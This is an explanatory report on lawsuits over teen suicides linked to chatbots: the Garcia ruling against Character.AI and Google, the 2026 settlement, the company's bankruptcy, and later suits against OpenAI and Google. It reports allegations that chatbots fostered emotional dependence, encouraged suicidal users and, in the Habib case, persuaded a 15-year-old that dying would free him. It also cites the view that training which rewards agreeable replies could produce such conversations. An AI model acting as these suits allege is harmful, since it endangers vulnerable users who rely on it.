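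Google said that it had not supplied a component of Character.AI. Conway agreed that Google would not be a supplier merely because Character Technologies had used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. She compared this to a case in which a brand-name drug company was not liable as a supplier when generic drug makers copied its label. But Garcia also alleged that the model behind Character.AI "was invented and initially built at Google" and that Google had contributed intellectual property to the app. On whether Google helped integrate the model into the app, Conway relied on the allegation that the app could not have existed without Google's cloud services and chips. Garcia alleged that the model's humanlike manner was a defect and led Sewell to attribute too much meaning to its output.

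The allegation about who built the model seems central to this theory. Renting out computers does not obviously amount to helping design what a customer runs on them, and Conway cited a case in which a company that had worked with Saturn on the design of its car seats had not participated enough. Goldman fears that any developer who lets others build on its model could become strictly liable for the results, and that developers would respond by keeping their models to themselves. Garcia answered that Google had done much more than an ordinary supplier and was a co-manufacturer.

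### Google as a helper

To claim that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies, Garcia had to allege that the startup committed a wrong, that Google actually knew about it, and that Google gave substantial assistance. It isn't enough that Google should have known. Google argued that nobody can aid and abet a strict liability offense, because a manufacturer can commit one without knowing of the defect. Conway rejected this argument. Garcia would have to prove that Google knew about the defect, even though she would not have to prove that Character Technologies did.

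Conway found that Google's internal research on LaMDA could support an inference that Google knew the startup was distributing a defective product. Goldman objects that Google or the startup may have dealt with the 2021 concerns before Sewell started using the app. Conway could not consider evidence of that on a motion to dismiss, but such evidence might have defeated the claim later.

Google could cite Twitter v. Taamneh against the claim that it had assisted the startup. In that 2023 case, the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack by letting ISIS use their services like everyone else. Conway distinguished the case, reasoning that Google offered its services only to sophisticated customers and had tailored them to the startup's needs.

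NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), two technology trade groups, answered that the startup had merely chosen and configured tools from Google's ordinary range. They said Conway's reasoning could make companies that provide payment processing or web security liable for whatever their customers do. Garcia argued that Google was not an ordinary vendor, because it had used the startup to release technology too risky for Google's own brand. She said that whether the two companies had dealt at arm's length was a disputed question of fact.

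After the order, Google spokesman José Castañeda said that the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app "or any component part of it", the Associated Press reported.

### The founders and the other claims

Shazeer and De Freitas argued that a Florida court had no power over them. Garcia conceded that the usual rules did not give the court that power, but she said the company was their alter ego, so the court's power over the company extended to them. Under Florida law she had to show that they went beyond owning and running the company and controlled it so completely that it had no independent existence, that they used it for an improper purpose, and that this caused the injury.

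Garcia's complaint alleged that the founders had personally written much of the model's code, set up the company to get around Google's safety rules, and left behind a "shell" when they returned to Google, though it did not use the term "alter ego". Conway denied the founders' motions but allowed them to refile after Garcia had 90 days to gather evidence about the court's jurisdiction over them.

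They did ask again. According to *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), her lawyers' September response to Shazeer cited messages Sewell wrote in the minutes before his death. Garcia had not been allowed to read them herself, because Character Technologies claimed them as trade secrets.

Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically require physical contact for such a claim, and the conduct also has to target the plaintiff or take place in her presence. Garcia herself dropped Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the suit.

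The negligence claims survived because Garcia alleged that the defendants, by releasing the app, created a foreseeable risk they could control. In response to the failure-to-warn claim, the defendants objected that Garcia had not shown a habit of reading warnings or restricting Sewell's use of technology. Conway found no rule requiring her to show this and accepted her statement that she would have kept him off the app if she had known the danger. The deceptive-practices claim survived because Garcia alleged that Sewell believed the characters were real, although she had not specifically alleged that he thought the therapist characters were licensed.

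The ruling did not involve Section 230. As of October 2025, no company had invoked it in the chatbot cases, according to Bloomberg Government.

### The attempt at an early appeal

In a statement published by the Center for Humane Technology, Meetali Jain said the ruling recognized Garcia's right to hold the companies accountable for "marketing a defective product". Conway had decided only that Garcia could try to prove the defect. The company accurately told Futurism that the court "was not ready to rule" on all its arguments. Neither the Associated Press report on the order nor Bloomberg Government's later article on the dispute quotes Marquez-Garrett.

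A defendant in federal court can't automatically appeal when it loses a motion to dismiss. As FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains, the judge can permit an immediate appeal on a controlling and debatable question of law if answering it might significantly shorten the case. Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal the ruling on speech, and Google asked for permission to appeal the one on aiding and abetting.

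FIRE supported the request because early rulings on new technology can have lasting influence. It cited the first federal appeals court decision on Section 230, from 1997, which hundreds of courts later followed. Conway did not find such outside briefs helpful and refused four requests to file them, according to Mealey's *Judge Won’t Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025). Mealey's *Family* (2025) reported that Garcia's side granted that the speech questions might be "controversial, important, or potentially influential" but said that answering them would do little to advance the case.

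In July, Conway denied both companies an immediate appeal. She said the case would go forward even if they won on appeal, and that the appeals court could not review her May ruling without analyzing Garcia's factual allegations, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025). The ruling remained a single trial judge's decision, which other courts may find persuasive but do not have to follow.

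## How did the suits end, and what does Marquez-Garrett say AI companies owe children?

The families settled before any of the Character.AI suits reached trial. On January 6, 2026, the two sides in the Texas case asked the court to pause it because they had a deal that would probably resolve the similar cases too, according to Mealey's *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026). The next day, Garcia and the defendants told Judge Conway they had agreed to a "mediated settlement in principle", according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026).

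The deal covers five cases: Garcia's, the Texas families', two in Colorado and one in New York. Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that Character Technologies, Google, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas settled with Garcia. Neither side has made the terms public. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability in the court filings, which is normal for a settlement.

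Conway dismissed Garcia's case on January 7 and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). In April the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida extended the deadline at the parties' request. In Colorado, the parties had signed their agreements by July 31 but were still waiting for a judge to approve a minor's settlement, according to MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026). Courts generally review settlements made on a child's behalf so that adults can't give up the child's claim for too little. The minor is presumably T.S., because the other Colorado case concerned Juliana Peralta, who had died.

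The only public dispute over the money was between lawyers. An Orlando firm claimed a share of Garcia's settlement for work by one of its former attorneys, and in June a judge rejected the claim because the firm's records contradicted it. The dispute suggests the lawyers expected a payment, but it doesn't show how much.

### What the settlement left undecided

The case settled without a finding on whether the app was defective or contributed to Sewell's death. Conway had refused the companies an immediate appeal, so no appeals court reviewed her order. The settlement also ended the dispute over whether Garcia could sue the founders in Florida, which was ongoing in December 2025, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

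The families settled two months before the Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. That verdict might have strengthened the families' position, but waiting would have been risky because Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October.

A week after the settlement, SMVLC and Character.AI issued a joint statement praising the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teen safety. SMVLC also told Legal Newsline that the deal resolved all the claims it had filed against the company over injuries to minors. The praise is weak evidence that the app had become safe, because parties often negotiate the wording of such statements as part of a deal, and SMVLC had argued in the Texas complaint that the company's earlier changes didn't work.

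### Character.AI's limits for minors

The company made its largest change before it settled. On October 29, 2025, it announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters, and it introduced a system for checking ages. It had previously allowed users as young as 13. Garcia's lawyers had proposed restricting the app to adults as a safer alternative design, and the company adopted something close to that for its main feature.

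Nobody outside the company can tell how much the suits contributed to the new age limit, because the company faced several pressures at once. In *Ensuring AI Safety*, Tech Justice Law Project, Garcia's co-counsel, said only that the limit followed its original suit, investigations by state attorneys general, and additional cases. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was also investigating how chatbots affect children. The company referred to "questions that have been raised" about how teenagers should interact with the technology.

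The families' lawyers told Fortune they were concerned about how the company would carry out the ban, and about its effect on children who had become emotionally dependent on characters and would suddenly lose them. Their concern follows from their own theory. If the app can make a child dependent, abruptly taking it away may also be dangerous, and Sewell died five days after his parents took his phone.

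### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Legal costs were probably not the main cause, because the company would have been losing money even without the suits. In 2025 it spent $10 million a month on computing, while its total monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million, according to the chief executive's declaration, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

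In its bankruptcy case, the company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). A buyer would then get the app without the company's debts, and anyone with an unpaid claim would have to seek payment from the proceeds of the sale. The early filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not address how the court would treat the lawsuits. Because the settlement terms are confidential, it isn't clear whether the families had been paid by then, or whether Google was paying part of the settlements.

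On December 2 the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for its consumer app with a bid of more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Disney won a license to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. The court was due to consider the sales on December 7 and 8 (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, 2026).

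The attorneys general of 42 states had already moved to block a sale because of what users had told the characters. They say the company's data includes chats from 2.1 million accounts belonging to American minors, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Garcia asked in 2024 for an order deleting models trained on improperly obtained data. She settled without a ruling on that request, and two years after she made it, the models were among the assets for sale.

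### A product like any other

Marquez-Garrett publicly claims that AI is a product like any other. If so, an AI company would owe children a reasonably safe design and a warning about any remaining dangers, as a toy maker does. A toy maker also has to expect that small children will put toys in their mouths, whatever the instructions say. Similarly, a chatbot company would have to plan for teenagers who are lonely or suicidal, or who lie about their age.

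Marquez-Garrett thinks the worst case is a company that knows its product is dangerous and releases it without a warning. This moral judgment also matters legally, because proof that a company knew of a danger supports a failure-to-warn claim and can persuade a jury to add punitive damages. That is also why Garcia's lawyers were interested in Google's internal warnings about LaMDA.

A warning can also protect the company. The ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* describes a radio host who sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT produced false information about him. He lost, partly because OpenAI had told users the output was sometimes incorrect. But telling users that a chatbot makes mistakes is different from warning parents that it might encourage a suicidal child. Even a frank warning may not help if parents never see it, and J.F.'s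 parents in Texas did not know he had the app.

Some lawyers doubt that the ordinary rules for products suit AI. John McGinnis, a Northwestern University law professor quoted by JURIST, argues against strict liability, which applies even when a company isn't at fault, because courts see the injury in front of them but can't weigh the benefits to many other users. He fears that companies would withhold systems that do more good than harm. His objection has much less force in Marquez-Garrett's worst case, in which the company knew of the danger and said nothing. James Gatto, a lawyer who advises on AI, told the ABA Journal that each case would depend on questions such as whether the user was at fault and what safeguards the company had.

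### The "perfect predator"

Marquez-Garrett calls chatbots a "perfect predator" and considers them more dangerous than social media. This is plausible, because a social media feed selects from posts that people wrote for a general audience, whereas a chatbot composes each reply for one user. It is also available all night and doesn't get tired. Nolan reports that some experts think chatbots' humanlike manner, long conversations and memory for personal details encourage users to form emotional bonds with them.

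"Predator" suggests a motive, though, and a language model doesn't need one to do what the suits describe, since training that rewards agreeable replies could produce the same conversation. The comparison with social media is hard to test. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, found in July 2025 that 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions and more than half used them regularly. Most of these teenagers evidently come to no grave harm, but the same is true of teenagers on social media, and the number of lawsuits doesn't show which is worse for the average child or the most vulnerable.

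Marquez-Garrett has also said that the suicide notes they have seen in AI cases seldom name a trigger, such as a breakup or bullying. This is a lawyer's observation about clients' cases, and the families who come to SMVLC already suspect a chatbot, often because they found the chats after looking for another explanation and finding none. The firm has filed AI suits over only a handful of deaths, although Marquez-Garrett may have seen notes from cases it did not file.

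Most people who die by suicide leave no note, and those who do often write apologies, expressions of love and practical instructions instead of an explanation, so a note that names no trigger is not unusual. A death without a psychiatric history is not unusual either. In data from 27 states, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2018 that just over half of the people who died by suicide had no known mental health condition. To show that AI cases are different, a researcher would have to compare these notes with notes by people of similar ages who did not use chatbots. The observation is a good reason to do that study and for investigators to check a teenager's chatbot history, but it can't establish what caused a death.

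### The Kids Online Safety Act

Marquez-Garrett also wrote an op-ed in the Los Angeles Blade supporting the Kids Online Safety Act, according to Seton Hall Law. The bill would require online platforms to take reasonable care that their design features do not contribute to certain harms to minors, including eating disorders and suicidal behavior. The Senate passed a version 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

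The Blade serves LGBTQ readers, and some LGBTQ groups had opposed the bill because they feared that hostile officials would use it to make platforms remove material that helps gay and transgender teenagers. Several dropped their opposition after the sponsors narrowed the bill in early 2024. Supporters say the duty it imposes concerns design, and critics such as EFF reply that companies will meet it by removing speech, a disagreement similar to the one in the lawsuits.

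The bill was written mainly for social media, so it might not cover a chatbot that has no posts from other users. A bill aimed at AI would fit Marquez-Garrett's theory more closely. Tech Justice Law Project, their co-counsel, endorsed one in October 2025 that would let victims sue AI companies under federal law.

### The suits against OpenAI

In November 2025, two months before the Character.AI settlement, Marquez-Garrett and Bergman filed seven suits against OpenAI. According to the Social Media Victims Law Center, they argue, as in Garcia, that the chatbot is a product and not merely a neutral platform. Four of the suits concerned people who died by suicide, and the other three concerned users who survived what their lawyers described as delusions or severe psychological harm.

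Marquez-Garrett represents Cedric Lacey, whose 17-year-old son, Amaurie, died by suicide. Lacey alleges that ChatGPT gave his son harmful responses when he was in crisis. Amaurie was the only minor among the seven users, so in the other cases the lawyers could not argue that the user was too young to understand what a chatbot is. They focused on GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and alleged that OpenAI cut short its safety testing to release it sooner. If proven, this would be close to the worst case Marquez-Garrett describes.

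ChatGPT is a general assistant that people use for homework and work, so OpenAI can point to much larger benefits than Character.AI can when a court weighs a design's risks. But ChatGPT normally doesn't play a fictional character, so OpenAI would find it harder to compare a conversation about suicide to dialogue in a story.

OpenAI responded that it trains ChatGPT to recognize distress, calm the conversation and direct people to real-world support. Its fullest defense came that month in an earlier suit, brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. OpenAI denied causing his death, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The terms-of-use argument is weak if ordinary product law applies, because manufacturers have to anticipate foreseeable misuse. The urgings to seek help could matter a great deal to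 a jury, though jurors would also want to know what else ChatGPT wrote to him. The ABA Journal reported that OpenAI had acknowledged its systems sometimes "did not behave as intended in sensitive situations".

The number of users makes causation harder to prove. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of its 800 million users (0.15%) discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week, according to JURIST. In a group that large, some people would die by suicide even if ChatGPT always responded well, so a plaintiff has to show that particular replies made a difference to a particular person. But a design flaw that makes such conversations only slightly worse could affect a very large number of people.

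### The chatbot cases in 2026

In February 2026 a California court brought together twelve suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Lacey's and the Raines' cases among them. Coordination lets one judge manage the evidence and rule on shared legal questions, but it doesn't settle whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its output is speech. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written a month earlier, noted that the court in the Raine case had not yet resolved duty, defect or causation.

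In another case, a woman sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. That argument would be less persuasive in a case like Lacey's, in which the person in danger was the chatbot's user.

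A North Carolina couple sued Google, alleging that its chatbot Gemini coached their 13-year-old daughter in planning suicide, as Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reported in November. Google can't respond that another company built the chatbot. The daughter used Gemini on a Chromebook from her school, which also puts her parents in a different position from families whose children downloaded an app.

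SMVLC and Tech Justice Law (2026) filed another suit against OpenAI in October, over the suicide of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. His family alleges that ChatGPT steered their chats toward philosophy without his asking and, over three months, persuaded him that to live is to suffer and that dying would set him free. Bergman said OpenAI had allowed Mathias to have discussions "far beyond his age and maturity".

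This may be the hardest version of the theory to defend, because the alleged harm came from ideas. Conway had excluded ideas from the product claims in Garcia, and a boy can find the same ones in a library. The lawyers' best answer is probably the one Mathias's father, Charbel Habib, gave when they announced the suit. He accepts that AI will help cure cancer but asks what purpose is served by letting it talk to children at all.
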